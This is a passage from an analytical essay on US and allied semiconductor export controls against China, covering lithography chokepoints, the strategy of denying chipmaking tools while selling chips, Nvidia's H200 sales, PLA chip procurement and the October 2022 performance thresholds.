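| 28 nm | Immersion lithography required | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | EUV lithography required | Less than 2 times | $0 |

A stricter threshold, such as 28 nm instead of 16 nm, leaves China with worse chips but costs the toolmakers more. Khan projected that fabs in China would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021, with 94 per cent going to American, Japanese and Dutch firms. About 45 per cent of that revenue would be gross margin, which is revenue minus production costs. He assumed that revenue would stay depressed for two years, until new fabs in other countries replaced the lost customers. A 28 nm threshold would then cost the firms about $6.3 billion in gross margin, compared with $920 million for a 16 nm threshold. These losses would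 double if the recovery took four years.

Another weakness of the 45 nm threshold, the most ambitious option, was that China already had substantial capacity at that level, so a ban on new machines would have had a limited effect on its supply of 45 nm chips. A 5 nm threshold would have cost the toolmakers nothing, because China had no fabs at that level, but it would have let China make chips nearly as economical as the best. Khan judged that 28 nm or 16 nm would be more sustainable than 45 nm and kept 5 nm as a fallback.

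His cost comparison used the best chips of early 2021. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips, so a fixed threshold leaves a country further behind each year if it can't build the machines itself.

### 7 nm chips without EUV machines

China has never received an EUV machine. Khan and colleagues wrote in a January 2021 CSET paper that the Dutch ban on exporting these machines to China prevented it from building capacity more advanced than 7 nm. SMIC has since used immersion machines to make 7 nm chips for Huawei phones. Those chips are at the limit of what SMIC could make with immersion machines, so they don't show that the chokepoint failed.

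The case is stronger evidence against controlling only EUV. Khan had also recommended restricting immersion machines, which neither the Netherlands nor Japan did when he wrote. China kept buying DUV machines, importing about 180 between 2021 and 2024, according to a figure cited in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Later restrictions blocked many advanced models, but Chinese fabs could still get one type of immersion machine when the forecast appeared in June 2026. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, aimed to end that access.

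CNAS (2025) reported that multipatterning with immersion machines dramatically reduces yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and makes production slower and more costly. It warned that China might still make enough chips to accelerate its AI progress if it used the technique on a large scale. China still produces AI chips without EUV, but the lack of it has so far kept Chinese fabs at 7 nm, a node that TSMC reached in 2018.

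### Can China build the machines?

Will Hunt, Khan and Dahlia Peterson estimated in *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (CSET, March 2021) that China would not develop commercial EUV machines for at least a decade and might never do so. They identified five things that could speed up China's progress: foreign components, government subsidies, copied or stolen designs, experienced engineers returning from abroad, and close cooperation between toolmakers and fabs.

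Chinese toolmakers were held back more by a lack of skilled staff and willing customers than by a lack of money. Hunt, Khan and Peterson thought the toolmakers probably had more funding available than they could use efficiently. About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for equipment companies abroad, and few went home, though those who did often got top jobs. The toolmakers also struggled to find fabs that would try their machines. A new tool needs years of testing and customer feedback before it is fast and reliable enough for mass production, and fabs had little reason to provide this when they could buy from ASML.

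The biggest recent developments have been in immersion lithography. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun producing its own immersion machines. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology had delivered its first five, and fabs were starting to test them for 28 nm production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China's recent imports averaged about 45 DUV machines a year, also far more than its own output.

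These deliveries allow a rough check on Chinese schedules. In 2020 another company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion machine by 2021 or 2022. China's first production machines of this kind arrived about four years after that.

EUV is much further away. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype of an EUV light source, one component of a complete machine, and said 90 per cent of its parts were Chinese. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the light source was three to five years from mass production and that its power and long-term stability were still major problems. Jo (2026) wrote in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that its performance fell far short of commercial requirements and that experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within ten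 years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies to lift their restrictions. According to James, China also had a prototype of a whole EUV machine, but it had produced no chips.

Forecasts of China's progress in lithography machines differ partly because forecasters define success differently. In March 2026 the chip analyst Dylan Patel predicted that China would have entirely domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Low and colleagues pointed out that ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 until commercial production began in 2019. They also called the wording of CSET's 2021 survey of seven experts vague. They instead counted success as fabs using the machines for large-scale commercial production. Starting from ASML's history, they expected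 Chinese DUV machines to meet this standard at 7 nm in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s.

A forecast based only on ASML's history can easily be wrong. Chinese engineers know that ASML's approach works and have extensive state support, advantages that ASML's history doesn't reflect. But ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and China would have to reproduce much of what they do. The decade in CSET's forecast ends in 2031, so it is too early to judge the forecast, but nothing China has shown by December 2026 suggests that it was too pessimistic.

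### Do controls speed up replacement?

China has made faster progress in other chipmaking equipment than in lithography. In a 2025 analysis, CSET found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese firms raised their share of the world market from under 3 to almost 9 per cent in etching and cleaning tools, and from 2 to 7 per cent in deposition tools. In lithography they gained almost nothing. Even in i-line machines, which make old types of chip, they had only 4 per cent of the market. CSET cautioned that market share lags behind technical progress, so these figures would not reflect a recent breakthrough.

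Critics argue that the controls are driving this growth. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says they "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. The timing offers some support, as China's share of the market for polishing tools, which flatten the wafer between layers, rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, just after the October 2022 rule. The argument is also plausible because Chinese toolmakers had lacked fabs willing to test their machines, and the controls gave fabs a strong reason to cooperate.

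CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* responds that China was already paying for this effort. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, and its rival AMEC received a state investment in 2015. The paper also says that China advanced most in the types of equipment that no government had controlled. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments tend to control the tools that China finds hardest to make. In 2016 the United States removed dry etching tools from its control list because Chinese firms had become competitive in them.

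The controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers find customers at home. This mattered most for simpler equipment such as polishing tools. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time for the most advanced chips, China still had less than 1 per cent of the market in 2024.

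## Deny the machines, sell the chips: the argument for keeping China dependent

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) proposed that the United States and its allies stop selling China chipmaking machines but keep selling it most chips. China would then have to keep buying advanced chips from abroad, and the sellers could refuse to supply its army and surveillance agencies. Khan developed this strategy in more detail in his January 2021 brief on supply chains.

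### How the argument runs

The strategy depends on four claims:

1. China can't build or maintain advanced fabs without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.
2. Without those fabs, it has to import advanced chips.
3. Only companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea make the best chips, so a few governments can decide together who in China may buy them.
4. Advanced weapons and surveillance systems need such chips, so refusing certain buyers would hold back the most dangerous uses.

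CSET's work on chokepoints supplied most of the evidence for the first claim. Khan and Flynn wrote that equipment makes up as much as 80 per cent of the cost of building a fab, though an industry association put it at 57 per cent of a fab's capital expenses. They added that China produced only about 2 per cent of the world's equipment. Khan also cited a 1986 CIA estimate that Soviet chipmaking, then eight to nine years behind, would have been a further decade behind without Western technology.

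The second and third claims rest on the economics of fabs. In 2019, 94 chipmakers made or planned to make chips at the 180 nm node, which dated from 1999. There were 26 at 45 nm, and only Intel, TSMC and Samsung at 5 nm. A leading fab cost more than $10 billion, and few companies could sell enough chips to pay for one. Khan and Flynn inferred that if subsidies helped a Chinese company reach the leading edge, it would displace an American, Taiwanese or South Korean fab instead of adding to the total. SMIC's subsidies between 2014 and 2018 exceeded 40 per cent of its revenue, compared with about 1 to 3 per cent for the three leaders. Blocking the machines would therefore also keep advanced fabs in friendly countries, which Khan made the second aim of the strategy.

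Khan wanted the allies to refuse chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators, companies that worked with the military, and anyone who meant to use the chips for purposes such as designing nuclear weapons. The allies could sell even the most advanced chips to other buyers.

The argument is weakest on how much leverage such sales give. Chips already in a Chinese data centre keep working whatever Washington decides, so the seller can only threaten to refuse future orders. That threat matters as long as new chips are much better than old ones and the buyer has no other source. Each refusal also gives other Chinese customers a reason to look for a supplier at home.

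### Why not ban the chips as well?

Khan and Flynn feared that a broad chip ban would create a captive market for Chinese fabs. Chinese companies that could no longer buy from Intel or TSMC would have to order from SMIC, and those orders would pay for its improvement. Something similar had already happened on a small scale when the United States stopped China's national supercomputing centres from buying Intel processors. The centres bought Chinese-designed processors instead, which Chinese fabs may also have made.

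Khan wrote that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the state gave its chip industry about $15 billion. His own notes suggest the first figure may be too high. One source he cited valued the whole Chinese chip market at $155 billion in 2018, and another estimate, which excluded chips that China re-exports inside finished products, implied less than $100 billion. Even on the lowest estimate, a ban on chip sales could have moved more money to Chinese chipmakers than the government was giving them.

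This objection to a chip ban holds only temporarily. A captive market helps a fab only if it can fill the orders, and a successful ban on chipmaking machines would prevent that. Khan and Flynn accepted this in a note, where they advised against chip controls only until equipment controls had limited China's capacity.

Khan's other objection had no such limit. He warned that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American semiconductor industry because it earned so much in China. But so did the toolmakers, whose sales he was willing to restrict. His brief gave these shares of company revenue:

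| Company | Main product | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment | 29% |
| Lam Research | Chipmaking equipment | 16% |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 15% |
| Intel | Processors | 27% |
| AMD | Processors and GPUs | 26% |
| Nvidia | GPUs | 24% |

Applied Materials was more exposed than Nvidia, but on Khan's account its lost Chinese orders would move to other countries, while Nvidia's would not. The world needs roughly the same number of chips wherever companies make them. If a Chinese fab can't buy an etching machine, a fab in Taiwan or Arizona will make the missing chips and need the machine instead. But if a Chinese internet company can't buy an American processor, nobody elsewhere has a new reason to buy it.

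### The predicted effect on Chinese fabs

Khan and Flynn estimated what would happen if China lost all its capacity at 45 nm and below. Their simple measure of capacity counts the wafers that fabs process each month. Their quality-adjusted measure counts the transistors on those wafers, so it gives much more weight to newer nodes.

| Share of world capacity | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
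| Chinese-owned fabs, by wafers | 15.2% | 10.6% |
| Chinese-owned fabs, by transistors | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| All fabs in China, by wafers | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| All fabs in China, by transistors | 6.1% | 3.3% |

Chinese companies would lose about 30 per cent of their share measured in wafers, but more than 90 per cent measured in transistors. They would still make many simple chips for cars and appliances. As the last two rows show, if the allies exempted fabs in China owned by American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies, more than half of China's transistor output would survive, though under foreign ownership. Khan and Flynn called the decision about these fabs difficult and suggested supplying the existing ones but refusing equipment for upgrades and new construction.

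These figures describe an end state but don't forecast when it would arrive. In each pair of rows, the controls remove the same 4.6 percentage points of wafer capacity and 2.8 points of transistor capacity, as one would expect if other countries rebuilt everything China lost. The estimate also assumes that China's imported machines would wear out and that Chinese engineers couldn't keep them running without the suppliers' help. Nine months later, Khan was more cautious, writing that advanced capacity would "freeze in place or even shrink" and calling the failure of existing machines the more speculative outcome.

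The data were also rough. Khan and Flynn treated each fab as if it made only its most advanced chips, and they included nodes that companies had only planned. By their own account, much of SMIC's 14 nm capacity was still aspirational. The estimate therefore roughly indicates how heavily China's better fabs relied on imported tools, but it hasn't been tested, because China kept buying immersion lithography machines for years.

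### What a machine ban would cost

Khan's 2021 brief estimated the cost of the machine ban by multiplying the figures behind his comparison of node thresholds: China's equipment spending, the allied share of that spending, the toolmakers' gross margin and the years of depressed sales.

$13.2 billion × 0.94 × 0.45 × 2 ≈ $11.2 billion

If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands cut off every fab in China, the loss would be about twelve times the $920 million lost under a ban limited to 16 nm and below, because only 8.2 per cent of the spending was for those nodes.

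Khan counted gross margin instead of revenue because a company that loses a sale also avoids the cost of building the machine. Gross margin pays for research, overheads and profit. If governments gave the toolmakers research money equal to the lost margin, he argued, the companies should be indifferent to the controls. Compensation for the narrow ban would have cost about $460 million a year, roughly a quarter of what the US government spent on semiconductor-specific research in 2019. For the broad ban, it would have cost $5.6 billion a year, more than three times that budget, although Japan and the Netherlands could have shared the cost.

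This argument depends on the lost demand reappearing in other countries within two years. After the Dutch government blocked ASML's most advanced machine, Peter Wennink, then the company's chief executive, also predicted that it would sell to "customer C and country D" instead. But some Chinese purchases would not have moved to another country. In late 2018, China was importing more American equipment than Taiwan was, despite having far less fab capacity, because subsidies encouraged extra buying and Chinese fabs were stockpiling.

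The brief contains no comparable estimate for a chip ban. Khan's claim that a ban would do irreparable harm rested on the companies' exposure to China and on work by others.

### The industry's warning about lost revenue

The best-known example of that work was a March 2020 Boston Consulting Group report, *How Restricting Trade with China Could End US Semiconductor Leadership*. As Khan summarised it, broad American controls on China would send the US semiconductor industry into decline. Chip companies pay for research out of their margins, so a company that loses a quarter of its sales may have worse products a few years later, and then lose customers outside China too.

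Khan accepted the report's warning for the case it assumed, in which the United States acted alone. He thought such controls usually failed. When Washington restricted satellite exports, foreign manufacturers took the customers. After it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, leading American chip companies saw median revenue falls of 4 to 9 per cent, and Huawei began to buy from other countries. Khan proposed restricting chipmaking machines instead of chips, jointly with every country that made the machines.

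Allied agreement solves less of the problem for AI chips. Nvidia and AMD had the whole market for discrete GPUs, the separate graphics processors that most AI developers use, so they had almost no Japanese or European rivals who could take their Chinese customers. A competitor would have to come from China, and an agreement among allies could not prevent that.

Nvidia's later results are strong evidence against the prediction of decline, at least for the company most affected by the AI chip controls. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales of data-centre chips to China. That was about 2.1 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue, which had doubled in a year, according to 黃 (2026), in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*, for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Nobody in 2020 could have counted on the AI boom that made this possible. But the boom also weakens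 the reason for treating chips and machines differently, because during a shortage another customer is waiting for every chip that China doesn't get.

The 2.1 per cent figure leaves out Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cited critics who trace as much as 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that new limits on such rentals could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. That is 10 to 14 per cent of annual data-centre revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect its total revenue.

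### Reluctant allies and Chinese self-reliance

The machine ban needed Dutch and Japanese help, and Khan admitted that the Netherlands might refuse. He thought agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement might be slow and difficult, so he proposed that a smaller group of chip-producing countries coordinate their controls and licensing. If the Dutch stayed out, the United States and Japan could still restrict other tools, such as those that etch a chip one layer of atoms at a time. He thought this would be more complicated and might not work for as long, since China was closer to making those tools itself.

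Washington could also use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign fabs from supplying Chinese customers, as it had done to Huawei in 2020, when TSMC complied. Khan recommended keeping that power for serious cases because it imposed American policy on allies, though threatening to use it might persuade them to cooperate. Persuasion has achieved only part of what he wanted. In November 2026, senators were still seeking a law to make countries such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026).

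A harder objection is that banning machines encourages China to build its own. Khan and Flynn could reply that China had already decided to. Its leaders wanted independence in chips by 2030 and planned to spend $150 billion over ten years. But of the first $12.7 billion from one state fund, 65 per cent went to fabs and only 8 per cent to equipment and materials. China was paying for factories full of foreign machines. The strategy was meant to exploit that dependence, and a ban gave China a clear reason to end it.

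Khan accepted that subsidies, recruitment and hacking might all increase, but he expected the lack of advanced fabs to hurt China more than those efforts would help it. Chinese engineers would get less practice, and Chinese toolmakers would lose the local customers they needed to test their products. He thought even a temporary ban could set the industry back for a long time.

That reasoning assumes a ban strict enough to stop the fabs. The actual controls left Chinese fabs running but unsure of their foreign supplies, and probably helped Chinese makers of simpler equipment find customers. In this respect, a partial ban may be worse than either a complete ban or none. Khan also wanted Washington to offer China looser machine controls in exchange for ending its chip subsidies. That deal would have weakened the leverage the strategy depended on, although he would have kept controls on core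 technologies such as lithography for the newest nodes.

### Dependence as a reason to sell

In 2025 the idea of dependence returned as an argument for letting China have more advanced AI chips. Nvidia and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that a ban handed the Chinese market to Huawei. They said Chinese developers who kept using American chips would keep writing software for them and find it hard to switch. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was still making the case in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country".

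Khan and Flynn also feared that a chip ban would send customers to Chinese suppliers, and their plan would have let civilian buyers have better chips than the Trump administration has been willing to approve. The two arguments differ on why China would stay dependent. In the 2020 plan, Chinese companies would keep buying because nobody in China could get the machines to make a comparable chip. The sales were safe because the machine ban came first. In the later argument, Huawei was already a competitor, and Chinese companies would keep buying because American chips were better and their software ran on them. The Chinese government can override that preference by ordering companies to buy other chips.

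The purpose of selling chips to China had also changed. Khan and Flynn valued the sales because they gave Washington the power to refuse some of them, so their plan required careful screening of buyers. Nvidia's aim was the sales themselves. A large market share could in principle also give Washington leverage, but only if officials were ready to use it against a customer that Nvidia wanted to keep.

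### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration moved in stages towards allowing sales. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration halted exports of the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to fit within American limits, in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. The arrangement giving the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds followed in August.

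In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump went further and said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 officials began reviewing applications case by case, subject to security conditions. The chips went from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan to the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff, and then to China. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Washington refused to let Nvidia sell chips from its newer Blackwell generation, and by late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's latest.

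US officials cleared the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Four Chinese companies highlighted in a committee report were on the Pentagon's list of businesses with alleged military backing. Khan's plan was supposed to make sales safe by refusing chips to companies that worked with the military, so if the Pentagon is right about these four, the approvals dropped that safeguard. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the licences.

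Few of the chips reached mainland China at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal". The main obstacle was now China's own import restrictions. According to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, China began to admit H200s case by case in August, but required each company to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. The allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips per company. Even after the first deliveries, Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

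The forecast was too low, since the $2.4 billion in sales came in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But in November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Kress, who had replaced Huang after his resignation the week before, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed H200s or related chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, told investors that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

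### When the customer refuses to buy

Khan and Flynn had assumed that if China couldn't make advanced chips and the allies offered to sell them, China would buy. In 2026 the Chinese government rejected most of the chips it was offered. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. In effect, China created the captive market for its own chipmakers that the dependence strategy was supposed to prevent.

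This damages Nvidia and Sacks's argument, which relied on Chinese customers preferring American chips. The customers did want them, but their government overruled them. It tests the 2020 plan less directly, because by 2026 Chinese leaders had seen Washington ban chip sales, permit them, ban them and permit them again, and had good reason to distrust any American offer. If China had never lost access to advanced chips, it might have gone on importing them, as it had for decades. Still, China's goal of independence was older than the controls, and Khan and Flynn gave little thought to what would happen if Beijing accepted worse chips for a while to reach it.

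Chinese companies can also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. Khan noticed this in 2021 and proposed that the United States and its partners vet large purchases of cloud computing and require a licence wherever exporting the same chips to the same customer would need one. Under his plan, this requirement would have covered the military and other dangerous users.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers far more customers. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It also extends licence requirements for the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.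 BIS issued the rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the existing limits through third countries, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026).

Renting chips to Chinese companies would arguably have suited the dependence strategy better than selling them, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at any time. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, so officials could still allow them to keep their civilian customers. If officials refuse, those customers will have another reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

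## Restricting users or restricting chips

Khan wanted the allies to keep selling advanced chips to civilian buyers in China but not to the army, which would work only if officials could tell the two apart. In 2022, three CSET researchers read the Chinese army's purchase records and concluded that controls on particular buyers were probably not enough. The alternative was to restrict chips by what they can do, whoever the buyer is. Officials then don't have to investigate every customer, but they need a legal definition of an AI chip that manufacturers can't easily design around.

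### A cloud company with one military customer

A hypothetical cloud company in Chengdu rents computing power to hospitals, game studios and online shops. It also rents to an army institute that trains software to spot vehicles in satellite images. The company orders 1,000 server-grade GPUs made in Taiwan.

An end-use control requires the seller to consider what the chips will be used for. It generally applies only if the seller knows, or has good reason to know, about a forbidden use. A buyer may truthfully say that it will use the chips to run a cloud service, but the same GPU can process hospital scans in the morning and satellite images in the afternoon, and the seller has no practical way to check.

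An end-user control depends on who the company is. A company can buy chips if officials haven't listed it and don't regard it as a military body. Listing it cuts off supply to the hospitals as well as the army, and the company may still be able to buy through an unlisted business. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government in November 2020 and reportedly transferred some of its research teams and advanced technology to it. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

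An item control works the same way whoever the company's customers are. If the GPUs are above the technical threshold, the seller needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. In that case, neither the army institute nor the hospitals can use the GPUs. If the GPUs are just below the threshold, the company can buy as many as it likes and rent them all to the army, unless a user control also applies.

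Khan would have refused chips to this company, because he wanted to exclude private businesses that worked with the military. But it is hard to find out which businesses do. In a note to his 2021 brief, Khan cited an estimate that the US Defense Department uses less than 1 per cent of the world's chips, and thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use much more. A ban on military buyers would therefore cost the chip industry little, but their orders are hard to find among everyone else's.

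Under a strategy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to remove barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector so that the army can use commercial technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October 2022 rule, says that this makes it harder to tell which items are for restricted uses and so weakens controls that depend on what an exporter knows. The bureau still used user controls. The same rule tightened the terms for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, and it also restricted certain goods for supercomputers in China, whoever owned them.

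### What the army's purchase records contained

Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu published CSET's *Silicon Twist* in June 2022, four months before the rule. They searched 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies made public in 2020. They looked for three kinds of chip that can train AI systems: GPUs, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, and chips designed for one kind of task.

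They found 24 contracts and could identify 97 individual AI chips in them. Nearly all came from four American designers: Nvidia, Intel, Microsemi and Xilinx, which AMD has since bought. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea had made them. The researchers also looked for orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei's HiSilicon, but CSET reported that they found none.

The army had bought the chips through seven Chinese intermediaries, none of which was on the Entity List or on a separate US list of military end users. CSET concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence from any government. Most were GPUs, which were not then controlled. The United States restricted sales to Chinese military users, but CSET explained that this restriction did not cover chips made abroad and shipped from outside the United States, even if an American company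 had designed them.

These findings are evidence of two problems. One was a gap in the law, which the United States could have closed by extending its military end-user rule to chips made in foreign factories. The other was that officials did not know who supplied the Chinese army (the PLA), and a better-drafted rule would not have solved that. CSET compared a crackdown on the intermediaries to whack-a-mole, because the army could turn to many other vendors. The army also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that used American chips. CSET wrote that a policy aimed only at the army and the big defence companies "would minimally affect the quality of systems and services sold to the PLA".

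The sample is too small and selective to measure the army's computing power. According to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, only 11 of the 24 contracts stated how many chips the army wanted. The army awarded nearly 2,000 classified contracts in the same period, and CSET could not see what they covered. CSET also could not confirm that the suppliers had delivered the chips, though it thought they were able to.

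The secret contracts matter most for the finding that the army wasn't ordering Chinese AI chips. eeNews Europe's *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China says report* noted that classified purchases might involve a different mix of chips. An army worried about foreign sabotage could well prefer Chinese chips for its most sensitive projects. The public total is also tiny, about a hundredth of the number of chips OpenAI used to train GPT-3. *Silicon Twist* is good evidence that the army wanted American chips and had an easy way to order them, but weak evidence of how much its AI work depended on them.

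Later researchers had much larger samples. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reported that military units and academies had made 540 requests for specific models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800. The bidders ranged from traditional defence suppliers to firms with a single employee.

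The one-person firms support CSET's case against relying on lists, because the army can replace such a supplier as soon as officials list it. But many of these requests came after October 2022, when the A100 was already under an item control. Suppliers were offering to find goods they could not legally import without a licence, though the records don't establish whether the chips arrived.

Universities are another route. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Nvidia GPUs were often buried in large orders for products from many vendors. C4ADS argued that the buyers' academic status hid ties to military and intelligence bodies. An item control makes such a purchase illegal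 even if no one can prove those ties, but someone still has to detect the purchase.

### Screening buyers or refusing the country

CSET's researchers proposed controls based on the technical features of high-end chips, to be agreed with the countries that made the chips, rather than a ban on AI chip sales to China. They estimated that China accounted for about a quarter of world demand, so an embargo would cost American designers billions of dollars a year. They also thought Taiwan and South Korea would be very hard to persuade to join one.

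One option short of a ban was for the Commerce Department to identify the chips that mattered for training AI and for partner governments to screen the buyers before each export. Khan had suggested a similar system in 2021, in which sellers would report who was buying AI chips and how many, perhaps every quarter, and governments would then restrict particular buyers if necessary. In both proposals, officials would use a chip's features to decide which sales to examine and the buyer's identity to decide whether to allow them.

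Screening brings back the problem that *Silicon Twist* uncovered. Officials would examine the Chengdu company's order because of the chips in it, but they would still have to discover the company's military customer. Screening would give them more information than they had in 2020, when these sales needed no licence, but it would not help much against a university or a shell company with a plausible explanation.

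The October 2022 rule avoided that question by applying a presumption of denial to every buyer in China of the most capable chips. For those chips, it came close to the embargo that CSET had warned against. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which Burga wrote with researchers from CNAS, says the controls are blunt because officials cannot reliably tell who holds AI chips after export, so they restrict them without regard to user or purpose. A dependable way to track chips would therefore strengthen the case for narrower rules.

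Refusing advanced chips to everyone also doesn't deprive the army of older ones. One commenter on the rule argued that Chinese military systems mostly used older chips made in China, which the controls would barely affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule, that some weapons might not need the best chips, but it said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons did. On this account, restricting advanced chips can slow the most demanding military work but will leave much of the existing arsenal untouched.

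### Khan's suggestions for a definition

Nvidia sells GPUs for games as well as for data centres, and the processor in a phone may have circuits for AI. A legal definition that covered all of these would stop much harmless trade. In three endnotes to his 2021 brief, Khan discussed which chips a definition should cover.

Khan started with how companies make the chips, suggesting that governments could monitor or restrict those with non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the channel that carries current usually stands up like a fin instead of lying flat as in older, planar ones, so the part that switches the current can surround the channel on several sides and control it better. Competitive AI chips generally came from the 16 nm node or newer ones, which used non-planar transistors. Transistor shape would be a more reliable criterion than node names, since Intel had introduced non-planar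 transistors at what it called 22 nm, TSMC at 16 nm and Samsung at 14 nm.

On its own, this test would cover far too many chips, because those in modern phones also have non-planar transistors. In his next note, Khan therefore proposed a performance threshold that only server-grade chips would meet. Training an advanced system takes clusters of such chips, so he saw no need to restrict the weaker ones in consumer devices.

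In the last of these notes, Khan argued that governments could leave general-purpose processors alone, because they were too slow and expensive for advanced AI. He also raised the possibility of treating training chips differently from inference chips, which run a system after it has been trained. A country that can download a trained model needs only inference chips to use it. Khan expected that governments would not publish the models most relevant to security, so anyone who wanted a similar system would have to train it. That made training chips the more important target in 2021. The distinction is less helpful now that developers release powerful models for anyone to download.

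### The October 2022 thresholds and the A100

The rule never defined an AI chip by name or purpose. It covered any chip that met two conditions, whether it was a GPU, a reconfigurable chip or something else:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory.
- Its processing score was at least 4,800.

To calculate the score, a company multiplied the number of operations the chip could do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it used. AI developers often use shorter numbers because a chip can process more of them in the same time. Multiplying by the length stops a chip from scoring higher just for using shorter numbers. In an example from BIS, a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers reaches the threshold exactly. A chip that does 600 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers gets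 the same score.

The company had to use the highest speed it claimed in a manual or brochure. It could not average in slower modes, but it could ignore the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, was just above the processing limit. Nvidia's specifications give it 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits:

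312 × 16 = 4,992

624 × 8 = 4,992

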